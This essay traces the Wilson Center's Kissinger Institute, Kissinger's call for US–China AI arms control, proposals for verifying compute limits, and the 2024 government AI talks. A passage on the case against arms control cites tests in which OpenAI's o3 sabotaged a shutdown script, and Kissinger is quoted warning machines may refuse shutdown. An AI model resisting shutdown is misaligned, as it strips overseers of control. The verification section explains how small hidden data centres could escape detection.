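# The Wilson Center's Kissinger Institute and US–China dialogue on AI

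## The institute's founding, purpose and critics, 2008–2024

The Kissinger Institute on China and the United States was a program of the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, D.C. It opened in July 2008 and was named after Henry Kissinger, whose secret visit to Beijing in 1971, as President Nixon's national security adviser, began the rapprochement between the two countries. The institute held lectures and seminars, published commentary and brought Chinese speakers to Washington until its programming ended in 2025, when the Trump administration cut back the Wilson Center. In his last years, Kissinger urged the two governments to agree on limits for artificial intelligence (AI), but he did so independently of the institute. The institute had a broader purpose, which its founders set well before AI became a diplomatic issue.

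### Charter, council and money

Congress created the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars (the Wilson Center) in 1968 as the national memorial to President Wilson. The Center belongs to the Smithsonian Institution but has its own board of trustees. The president appoints ten trustees, and several cabinet secretaries serve because of the office they hold. The Kissinger Institute's standing was odd because the secretary of state was a trustee of its parent body, yet nobody at the institute spoke for the government and its meetings were not official talks.

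Public and private money funded the Wilson Center. Its *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), a request to Congress, gives unaudited figures for fiscal 2023 of $15.0 million in federal appropriations and $18.6 million in spending from other funds, chiefly grants, gifts and endowment income. On those numbers, the federal share was about 45 percent. An undated Wilson Center page about its funding instead put the private share of the operating budget at 70 percent. The budget figures are the better guide to the institute's later years because they are dated and include amounts. They also show that the Center took in only $7.2 million from non-federal sources in 2023 and drew its reserves down from $43.0 million to $31.6 million to cover the rest of its non-federal spending.

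The institute opened on 29 July 2008, ten days before the Beijing Olympics. The Wilson Center's *Inauguration of the Kissinger Institute on China and the United States* lists among the speakers Yang Jiechi, then China's foreign minister, and Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser. Kissinger told the guests that the two countries "no longer have a common enemy, but a common opportunity", according to AFP's *Institute to promote US-China relations inaugurated in Washington* (2008). The common enemy had been the Soviet Union. In *China-US Relations in the New Century* (2008), Yang said he hoped the institute would strengthen the voice of Americans who favoured closer ties with China. He also announced that it would cooperate with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a Beijing organisation led by a former vice foreign minister.

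The institute had an advisory council of about twenty people. Its co-chairmen were Kissinger and Xu Kuangdi, a former mayor of Shanghai who headed the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In the early years the other American members included Indra Nooyi of PepsiCo, the insurance executive Maurice Greenberg, Richard Adkerson of the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, and the former cabinet secretaries George Shultz, Robert Rubin and Carla Hills. The Chinese members included Tung Chee-hwa, the former chief executive of Hong Kong, a former ambassador to Washington, and the heads of China's sovereign wealth fund and of a state-owned offshore oil company, shipping line and steelmaker. Yang Jiechi's brother, who ran a foreign policy institute in Shanghai, was also a member.

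The makeup of the institute's advisory council suited an organisation that wanted access and steady relations. Many of the American members ran companies with a plausible commercial interest in China, and nearly all the Chinese members had made their careers in the state or in state-owned firms. The council included no human rights advocates, military officers or heads of technology companies. The Wilson Center said in its founding release that the council would review the institute's programs and finances, but its role was advisory and the trustees kept control of the Center.

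The institute's funders are harder to identify. The Center wrote in the same release that money for its regional institutes came almost exclusively from private donations, endowment earnings and grants, but it named no donors. Its 2024 budget document lists endowments of $6.5 million for the Kennan Institute, the Center's Russia program, and $5.7 million for the Indo-Pacific Program, but none for the Kissinger Institute. The institute therefore probably depended on gifts and grants that had to be continually raised.

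Under its *Statement of Principles on Private Gifts*, the Wilson Center published all gifts above $1,000, and its trustees had to approve money from foreign governments or entities they controlled, a rule that would have covered the Chinese state companies on the council. But donors to the Center did not necessarily fund the institute. The investor Mark Fuchs, for example, is listed as a member of the institute's later advisory board in the Center's *Global Advisory Council* and as a contributor in its *2020 Donors*, but nothing connects his contribution to work on China. The council also overlapped with the China-United States Exchange Foundation, which Tung founded in Hong Kong and which lists Kissinger, Xu and Rubin among its advisers. This overlap is not evidence that the foundation paid for anything at the institute.

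### Two directors and three questions

Robert Daly, who ran the institute for most of its life, was its second director. J. Stapleton Roy, a career diplomat who had been US ambassador to China from 1991 to 1995, led it from its opening until August 2013, when the Wilson Center (2013) announced Daly's appointment. Roy stayed on as a senior adviser. Daly had served as an American diplomat in Beijing around 1990, had interpreted for Kissinger and President Carter, and from 2001 to 2007 was American director of the Hopkins–Nanjing Center, a graduate school in China that Johns Hopkins and Nanjing universities run together. Roy's background was in negotiation between governments, while Daly's was more in language and education. At Daly's suggestion, the institute held some of its events entirely in Chinese.

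Under Daly, the institute organized its work around three questions, listed in the Wilson Center's *FY2017 Budget Justification*: how China sees itself, what the two countries assume about each other as competitors and partners, and how each views its role in shaping world order. The Mandarin lectures addressed the first. For the second, the institute was working with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a Chinese military research body on a survey of elite and popular opinion in both countries. For the third, it was building a bilingual database on how far each country complied with international rules. These projects were meant to find out what people on the other side thought, and did not include negotiating texts or treaty proposals.

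The institute's everyday output, such as its newsletter, *The Month in U.S.-China Relations*, was more modest. Pho (2017) introduced the April 2017 issue with a short comment on President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Florida, doubting that their good will would last or that China would "solve" North Korea to Trump's satisfaction. Dozens of annotated links to other people's reporting followed, on subjects from Taiwan to beef exports. The item closest to AI was about Baidu, the Chinese internet firm, buying an American machine-vision company.

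Later that year the Center planned a day-long seminar on "American Relations with a Risen China" for 18 October. The Wilson Center's *The Wilson Forum Inaugural Event* lists the Harvard scholar Graham Allison on whether the two countries could escape war, a session on Chinese cyber policy and the screening of foreign investment, Daly on the contest for soft power, and an invitation-only lunch with Kissinger. The Center also invited sponsors to support the series, a small sign that Kissinger's presence and its fundraising were closely linked.

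The institute put Chinese speakers in front of American audiences and did research with Chinese partners. How much of this counts as dialogue with China depends on the definition. Track II dialogue is a narrower category, consisting of unofficial meetings between scholars, former officials and other experts from two countries, the results of which may go to their governments. In its March 2024 budget document, the Wilson Center listed three dialogues in which the institute played a leading part. One was with South Koreans and one with Canadians, both about China, and the third was about maintaining scholarly exchange between the United States and China. None was about AI, which the Center had assigned to a separate unit, its Science and Technology Innovation Program.

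### From engagement to "a cold war"

The institute grew out of engagement, the American policy of dealing with China through trade, exchange and regular diplomacy. The term also refers to the school of thought in favor of that policy. From about 2017, the prevailing view in Washington was instead strategic competition, the idea that the two countries are long-term rivals in power, technology and influence.

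The institute's descriptions of its work shifted from cooperation towards competition. In 2008 its purpose was to strengthen cooperation between the United States and China. In the fiscal 2017 budget document, its mission was to ensure that "informed engagement remains the cornerstone" of relations. The *WC annual report 2020* describes it as working with the Wilson Center's Asia and Russia programs on events about "Geo-Strategic Competition". The Wilson Center (2023) then announced a new institute for strategic competition, with money from the Wahba Foundation. In March 2024 the Kissinger Institute's own entry in the budget document began by stating that the two countries "are engaged in a cold war", and included the regulation of technology among the areas of competition.

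By then the institute had dropped engagement from its mission. The Wilson Center's *Kissinger Institute on China and the United States* gives the later wording, which says that China policy should serve long-term American interests and rest on an understanding of Chinese history and culture. The emphasis on understanding would also have suited the institute in 2008. Daly's staff had dropped the hope of partnership but still believed that Americans make worse policy when they misread China. They titled their program for the new period "Keep Cool".

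In 2007, before Washington turned against engagement with China, the journalist James Mann argued in *The China Fantasy* that the policy had failed. In the book's subtitle, he accused American leaders of explaining away Chinese repression. Mann argued that trade and prosperity would not by themselves make China democratic, and that politicians who promised otherwise were promoting a policy they wanted for other reasons. The institute's circle knew the argument. Mann and Roy both lectured on a Wilson Center course for schoolteachers in July 2009, and the book was on the reading list, according to History News Network's *Woodrow Wilson Center Holding Summer Institutes for High School Teachers*.

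Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner broadened this criticism in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2018. Both had worked on Asia policy in the Obama administration, so they were partly criticizing their own side. They argued that commerce and diplomacy had not opened China's politics or economy, that American military power had not stopped Beijing from challenging the balance of power in Asia, and that membership in international institutions had not bound China to their rules. Their argument has force even for someone who never expected China to hold elections, who can still ask why the United States helped a rival grow rich and strong and got so little of what it had been promised in return.

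Roy put a narrower form of the charge to Kissinger on 13 September 2018, at a gala for the Center's fiftieth anniversary and the institute's tenth. According to the Wilson Center's transcript, *‘The Key Problem of Our Time’*, he mentioned recent claims, without saying whose, that American policy had failed because development had not turned China into a liberal democracy as it was supposed to. He then suggested a reply by citing a 1968 essay in which Kissinger had questioned the American belief that constitutional democracy follows economic progress, and had observed that industrialisation tends to confirm the system of government that brought it about.

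Kissinger answered that the opening to China in the 1970s was meant to add a counterweight to the Soviet Union and to give Americans, in the middle of the Vietnam War, some hope of a more peaceful world. He and his colleagues hoped that the two sides' values would converge, but for the sake of peace they felt obliged "not to make the transformation of China such a goal" that everything else stopped. He preferred American democracy and wanted to promote it by example; he said one could not "undo historical evolution with short-term pressures".

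This is a good defence of Kissinger himself. The 1968 essay predates China's economic reforms by ten years, and nobody can fairly say that he was taken in by the theory Mann attacked. It is a much weaker defence of engagement, because Roy had asked about the goal that Americans were given for the policy, and later presidents did recommend trade with China partly as a way to bring about political change. Kissinger said only that whether the United States had systematically tried to bring democracy to China was "a very difficult issue to answer", and went back to his own views.

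Kissinger also conceded much of the economic charge without being asked. He said the early deals with China had favoured the Chinese side, and that Washington accepted them because a stronger China helped counterbalance the Soviet Union. That reason disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. He did not explain why the United States then took so long to insist on balance, except to say that China had grown faster than anyone predicted. He expected calm discussion to settle the 2018 trade dispute, but the resulting tariffs were still in place when he died in 2023.

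Kissinger's one example of quiet pressure working came from the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration told the Soviet ambassador that it would watch how Moscow treated Jews who wished to emigrate. By Kissinger's account, the number leaving rose from about 700 to 37,000 in three years, then fell to 15,000 once the matter became an issue in American politics. Even if his figures and explanation are right, the example offers little evidence about whether patience changes a political system, because a government can grant permission to leave and later withdraw it.

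Another part of Kissinger's argument holds up better because it assumes nothing about what China will become, and a supporter of strategic competition could accept all of it. Kissinger recalled that on taking office he read the American war plans and found the consequences "monumental", so he sought to discuss them with the other side. He said weapons had since become so complex that nobody fully understood them, and he worried that machines might set their own goals. Rivals in that position have to keep talking, he said, so that they do not drift into war through miscommunication or accident. He wanted this dialogue alongside military strength, and told Roy that he would not want China to be the stronger power in 2025.

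### Objections to the institute itself

Most of the dispute over engagement concerned decisions that governments made before the institute existed, so it cannot be blamed for them. A few critics did target the institute itself. Jerome Keating, a commentator in Taiwan, wrote in *The New Kissinger Institute*, published on his own website two days after the opening, that the institute was a gain for the "China lobby" and would be a mutual admiration society of Kissinger's friends and Chinese propagandists. He offered no evidence about the institute's work, and it had done hardly any by then. The later record partly contradicts him, since propagandists for Beijing would not have described the US–China relationship as a cold war. He also asked who was funding the institute, which was a fair question, and the Center's published accounts still do not fully show this.

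A former Wilson Center employee also objected to the Center honouring Kissinger at all. *Why the Wilson Center Had To Go*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason the week after the Center's staff went on leave in April 2025, welcomed the closure. The writer had resigned over the platform the Center gave to Guillermo Lasso, a former president of Ecuador, and called the Kissinger Institute another stain on the Center's credibility. The article holds Kissinger responsible for death and displacement on a vast scale, citing coups in Chile and Argentina, mass killing in East Timor and Bangladesh, and the bombing of Cambodia and Laos.

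The writer objected to the institute's name, and did not discuss its publications or whether engagement with China was wise. Historians disagree about Kissinger's share of the blame in several of those cases, but the objection does not depend on all of them. It concerned the name, so Roy and Daly could not have answered it by running better programs. The Center had chosen the name deliberately. In its founding release, it dedicated the institute to Kissinger's "legacy and vision" of relations with China, and his standing in Beijing was a large part of what the institute had to offer.

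## Kissinger's call for AI arms control, 2018–2023

Kissinger became interested in AI late, through the technology industry rather than the institute that bore his name. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google, encouraged him to attend a conference talk on AlphaGo, a program that later beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Kissinger then held informal discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities, and in June 2018 he published the essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* in The Atlantic.

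He argued there that ordinary automation pursues goals people have prescribed, whereas AI "establishes its own objectives". He worried that it would misread instructions, change how people think and reach conclusions it could not explain. He did not mention China or arms control, and asked Washington only to consider a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers". The claim about objectives was loose, since Kissinger wrote a few paragraphs later that AI playing Go has one purpose, to win, which its designers had chosen. But he kept returning to the idea, and it later became his reason for urgency.

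Three months later, Kissinger raised AI in a conversation about China at the institute's tenth-anniversary gala. According to the Wilson Center transcript, he told Roy that the world could now be affected by "the goals our machines decide to set for themselves". Roy's next question was about Russia, and neither man returned to AI.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2019, the journalist Thomas Friedman asked whether AI needed rules like those for nuclear weapons. *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration*, in the student newspaper The Tech, reports that Kissinger was doubtful. He said that arms control had been a "theory of numbers" and that the transparency it required would be very hard to establish for AI. He added that "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". This incentive for secrecy is a worse problem than technical difficulty,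 because it gives a state a reason to refuse inspectors even when they could do the job.

In November 2019, while in Beijing for the New Economy Forum, Kissinger asked to join its session on AI, where he appeared with Schmidt and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu recalls asking whether the United States and China would manage the technology together or use it to harm each other. Kissinger replied that the basic question was whether they were becoming true adversaries, and warned that if they diverged they would compete across the world. Fu blames Washington for the lack of cooperation and may have stressed the common ground, but her account fits what Kissinger said afterwards.

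In spring 2021, Kissinger told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that even if both sides could win a high-tech conflict, they should "limit it by some kind of understanding", Zheng reports in *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*. He was in effect proposing arms control, but without specific terms. He also wanted the United States to stay strong in AI. Later that year he published *The Age of AI* with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, an MIT dean. According to Fu, they thought that nobody could or should halt the technology, and that Washington and Beijing should talk at several levels until they shared a strategic vocabulary and knew each other's red lines.

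Kissinger's tone sharpened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *The New Human-Machine World* (Berkowitz, 2023) quotes the three co-authors' view that it could transform human thinking more than anything had since printing. In May 2023 Kissinger told *The Economist* that machines might soon "refuse to be shut off". He attributed this to scientists who "know more than I do" (Bove, 2023, *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China*). In the same interview he compared US–China relations to Europe before the First World War.

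### The proposal of October 2023

Kissinger and Allison (2023) turned these warnings into a proposal in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. *Foreign Affairs* published it on 13 October, a month before President Biden and Xi Jinping were expected at a summit of Pacific economies in San Francisco.

The article's history begins in 1946, when the United States offered to transfer its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority if all other countries agreed not to build their own. The Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison grouped several current proposals with this failed plan, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global regulator. Each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They wrote that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

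The United States has given up a class of weapons during a major rivalry before. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was advising him and the Soviet Union was still the country's main enemy. But the United States still had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons had no commercial value, so the case gives only limited reason for optimism about AI.

Narrower measures did better. While still in an arms race, Washington and Moscow found that neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and that each was safer if the other kept its weapons out of the wrong hands. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they stopped testing in the atmosphere. They agreed to ceilings on missile launchers only in 1972, when each side knew it would be destroyed if it attacked. The order is important for AI because the ceilings required a stalemate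 and extensive counting of weapons, while the early measures required a shared danger and little counting.

Kissinger and Allison saw the differences between AI and nuclear weapons as "at least as significant as the similarities". They argued that private companies lead in AI and would give too little weight to national interests. Nuclear weapons were physical objects that could be counted, while AI develops largely in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly see its deployment. Nuclear arms control took decades, but limits on AI would have to come before countries built it into their security systems and machines began setting their own objectives. Some experts expected this within five years, a more specific timeline than the 2018 claim had offered.

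"The Path to AI Arms Control" asked Biden and Xi to start modestly, with a long private conversation. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. They would then set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts, modeled on Track II dialogue. Formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow. At home, a national commission would propose mandatory rules, including continuous assessment of the computing power used for training and tests for extreme risks before a model's release.

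Kissinger and Allison did not specify which models or capabilities the two countries should limit, or how to check compliance. Biden and Xi did meet that November and agreed to official talks on AI.

### What an inspector could count

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspections worked. The two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. An American team could go to a Russian base at short notice, pick one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each hold a single warhead. The Russians could cover the re-entry vehicles, but the team still had to be able to count them. If the team counted five on a missile listed as carrying four, the list was false.

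Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and every missile had a unique identifier. Even this system depended on politics, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, eight months before Kissinger and Allison cited the treaty as a success. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The method does not work for AI models. A model is a computer file that its owner can copy in any quantity, so an inspector would learn little by counting copies. The inspector would need to know what the model can do and who is running it. That would require testing the model, and the owner would fear that testing could allow someone to steal it.

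Chips are a better candidate for inspection because they are physical and expensive, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could start now by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave, which would be similar to a missile inspection.

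It would not find undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as Nvidia's widely used H100, they would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

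Whether that matters depends on the limit. The strictest proposal in their survey bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and the loosest allow up to 10<sup>27</sup>. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed at a precision common in training.

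| Chips at the site (H100 or equivalent) | Power use | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for the building's size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

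One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips, too small for the classifier to find, could break the strictest limit in a month. It would need about 80 years to reach a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, unless many hidden sites trained one model together. Counting chips could therefore support a generous limit much more easily than a strict one. Verification gets harder as training methods improve, because a dangerous model then needs less computing and the limit has to fall.

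The inspector also has to find out what the declared chips are doing, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, whereas a warhead has only one use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the data centre log its jobs, that inspectors rerun a sample on computers both sides trust, and that the operator show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a banned training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six separate checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors for measurements such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The researchers think a determined state could probably get round the technical checks until research advances, and that it is unclear how well the human ones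 would work.

A cruder option is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Article VII of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to do this and inspectors to make sure the chips stayed off. This would require little technology, but it would burden the owners heavily, since they would lose whatever the chips could have earned.

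### The case against, and the replies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the idea altogether. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, from ideas they had developed in conversation with it.)

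These critics also expect China to cheat on any AI arms control agreement while American law holds American companies to its terms. They think Beijing favours such agreements because it is behind and a slowdown would help it catch up. They want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg take the danger seriously, citing tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Kissinger gave a similar warning in 2023, relying on what others had said.

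Their point about cheating is strong wherever inspection is weak. The Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons program after joining the 1972 ban on such weapons, which had no inspection system. But they overstate the case against verification. They write that computing time is not open to inspections or ceilings, yet export controls also depend on knowing where chips go and who uses them. The leaks they cite, such as a Singapore fraud case over servers containing restricted chips, also weaken the case for export controls, their preferred policy. A treaty could at least put inspectors inside Chinese data centres, which export controls cannot do.

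Allison (2024) had dealt with part of this earlier in *The National Insecurity of AI*, which answered strategists who thought it a "fool's errand" to discuss AI risks with China. When the United States developed electronic locks to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, he wrote, it had an interest in the Soviet Union having them too. This is a good example because a government has little reason to cheat on a precaution that protects it from its own officers. But it doesn't show that a government would keep to a limit on capabilities, where it could gain by cheating. Allison had also become more cautious about the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, and now called the differences "more salient than the similarities". At Davos in January 2026 he called for continuous private conversations between Washington and Beijing, but Xu's (2026) report of his remarks, *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual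 Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, does not mention AI limits.

The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, makes the fullest recent defence of Kissinger's proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), published six weeks before Dodge and Hochberg's article. He draws the opposite conclusion to theirs from China's weaker position. He argues that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but that China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and has reason to fear an American cyberattack. He wants the two countries to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws in spring 2026.

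Ferguson gives China a plausible motive to sign, but not necessarily to comply, and he does not explain how anyone would verify compliance. Time is also short. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, and once a developer publishes such a model, nobody can recall the copies.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes a narrower position that is easier to defend. It rejects both a trade of advanced chips for Chinese safety promises and a wider détente over AI. It recommends talks confined to the most extreme risks, and notes that a leading Chinese laboratory now has its own tests for them. Dodge and Hochberg's objections to counting and capping mostly do not apply here, since two governments can compare test methods without counting anything. Such talks would also be close to the first step Kissinger and Allison asked the two presidents to take.

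Biden and Xi reached one understanding of this limited kind in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, calls it their first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks (Sullivan 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Neither side gave up anything it is known to have wanted, and neither can verify that the other is complying.

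### The institute's part

Apart from the 2018 gala, the Kissinger Institute had little part in this. When Kissinger died in November 2023, the Wilson Center and the institute published a tribute to his China diplomacy and to three of his books, *Diplomacy*, *On China* and *World Order*. The tribute mentioned his trip to China that year but not AI, *The Age of AI* or the proposal he had published the month before.

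On 1 December 2023 Daly hosted an hour-long online discussion between Roy and Winston Lord, who had accompanied Kissinger on the secret trip to Beijing and later served as ambassador there. The event notice, the Wilson Center's *Remembering Henry Kissinger* (2023), says Roy had been vice chairman of Kissinger's consulting firm. It doesn't mention AI or include a transcript, so it is unknown whether the subject came up. The Council on Foreign Relations gave Kissinger's interest in AI more attention. Its symposium on his career, *The Middle East, Cold War, and Emerging Technologies*, included a session on the nuclear age and AI with Allison and Ferguson.

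There is no evidence that Daly or the institute took up the arms-control proposal, which was Kissinger and Allison's own. The two wrote that they had spent two years exploring the issues with technology leaders, and they did not mention the institute.

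## Daly's commentary and the first US–China AI talks, 2019–2024

Robert Daly, the institute's director, worked on China rather than on AI or arms control. He treated technology as one part of a wider contest for power and influence. His known statements about AI are few and short, but they show why he expected that contest to last, and therefore why he could have hoped for little from the official AI talks that began while he was director.

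### Technology in Daly's view of the rivalry

According to the Wilson Center's *What Is Strategic Competition?*, the center's Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition asked scholars and guests what "strategic competition" means, whether Washington and Beijing understand it differently, and what the goals should be. Daly gave his definition in a video, but the Wilson Center posted it without a transcript, so his testimony to Congress is a better guide to his thinking.

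In June 2015 a House subcommittee asked whether Chinese influence threatened academic freedom at American universities. Daly (2015), in *Is Academic Freedom Threatened by China's Influence on U.S. Universities?*, replied that members should first ask whether China had any such influence. He began with Yung Wing, who in 1854 became the first student from China to earn an American degree, and said that nearly all the influence since then had run from the United States to China. His confidence in American institutions was typical of engagement with China.

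Daly made his fullest known statement on technology on 12 March 2026, after he had left the institute and joined the Asia Society, a non-profit based in New York. In *The Campus Influence Debate and American Security*, he told a Senate committee that the US and Chinese governments see technological leadership as the heart of their strategic, economic and soft power rivalries (Daly, 2026). He listed fields in which he thought China leads the world, including biotechnology, 5G and shipbuilding, and called the two countries "neck-and-neck" in AI, quantum technology and nanotechnology.

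Others in the debate over AI limits disagree with that ranking. Ferguson wants an agreement and Dodge and Hochberg oppose one, but all three think China is behind and that this is why Beijing is interested in talks. Daly didn't name any models or give a measure to support his ranking. If he is right about AI, their explanation is wrong, and China would give up about as much as the United States by accepting a limit.

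Daly's main concern in 2026 was where new technology comes from. He said the Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy promised American leadership in AI without mentioning universities, which train the people who do the work. Many of those people are foreign. Immigrants had won 40 percent of American Nobel prizes in chemistry, medicine and physics since 2000, yet new international enrolments had just fallen by 17 percent in a year. Over the previous decade, China had increased its research spending by an average of 14 percent a year and the United States by 3.7 percent, which left China with 28 percent of the world total and the United States with 29 percent.

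Daly said China had stolen a great deal and still did, but he thought it had caught up mainly by saving, investing, building universities and inventing things itself. He argued that the United States could not match China's scale, because it has fewer people, or its speed, because Chinese companies are lightly regulated and often subsidised. He therefore wanted Washington to pay for research and keep attracting foreign talent. He called suspicion of the Chinese Communist Party on campuses "not only reasonable, but essential", a clear change of emphasis from 2015. But he thought the evidence of harm was thin, and noted that no court had convicted anyone at a university of spying for China.

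This is a plan for competing with China. Daly did not discuss export controls on chips or the case for AI talks, so his position on both is unclear. He came closest to recommending dialogue when he asked Congress to encourage Americans to study in mainland China, where they might form relationships that "may one day reduce adversity". He ended by citing the president of the American Mandarin Society, who said that anyone who wants to keep being surprised by developments like DeepSeek should neglect the study of China. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025. Daly saw the rise of Chinese AI as another reason to continue the institute's longstanding work.

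### From Woodside to Lima

Official talks on AI grew out of Biden and Xi's meeting at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) records in a single sentence that the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The two sides announced no date or agenda. The Carnegie Endowment called the result modest at the time and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

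The presidents made more progress that day on military communication, resuming high-level contacts and calls between regional commanders. Biden also told Xi that he would keep advanced American technology from being used against the United States. Washington was thus offering to discuss AI's dangers while limiting China's access to the chips that AI needs.

Daly had low expectations. Shortly before the summit, he told The New Yorker that neither country was "willing to reconsider its nation's interests or goals" (quoted in The Week's *Did the Biden-Xi meeting move the needle or maintain the status quo?*). The quotation is about the relationship as a whole and does not mention AI, but it describes the next stage of the AI talks fairly well.

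American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names two heads of the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's delegation was instead led by a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

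China's delegation also included its science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The US delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, which suggests that military AI was not the main subject.

The talks were private and produced no joint statement. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compared the separate summaries that the governments issued the next day. The White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not explain what the misuse was. It also wanted to keep lines of communication open as part of managing competition.

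China's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs published in Chinese and English, did not mention misuse. The foreign ministry wrote that the United Nations should take the leading role in governing AI, and that it had objected sternly to American "restrictions and pressure". The White House left that objection out of its summary. Both governments agreed that AI carries risks as well as benefits, but Geopolitechs judged that the meeting had produced very limited consensus and no material outcome.

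The judgement is fair, though a first meeting could have been useful without an agreement. Each side described how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them, which is roughly what Kissinger and Allison had wanted the two presidents to do in person. The scope of the talks was a harder problem, and officials of this rank could not settle it. American officials wanted to discuss safety separately from the chip restrictions, while Chinese officials treated the restrictions as part of the subject.

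There is no known comment on the Geneva meeting from Daly or the institute.

The one substantive result came at the presidents' last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, when both supported human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints the two governments' accounts, which both include this point. Only the American account adds that the presidents stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

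The two governments' shared wording therefore covers only one decision, not the software that might detect an incoming missile or recommend a target. A president who relies on such software could keep formal control and still be badly misled. Neither government announced another round of AI talks.

Even so, Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made the statement before. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) adds that China had not made it on its own either. The two countries had made no progress on their dispute over chips. Xi criticised "small yard, high fences", the American slogan for tightly guarding a few technologies, and Biden's staff were urging the incoming Trump administration to keep the controls.

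In Lima, both presidents also rejected the idea of a new cold war. By the Chinese account, Xi said nobody should fight one and nobody could win it, and Biden said the United States did not seek one. The Kissinger Institute had told Congress eight months earlier that the two countries were already in one. A recording on the institute's page at the Wilson Center, probably from around this time, is titled "Navigating the New Cold War: US-China Relations Post-Election". Presidents have diplomatic reasons to avoid the phrase, while Daly's staff did not speak for the government and could use it freely.

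### How a Track II dialogue works

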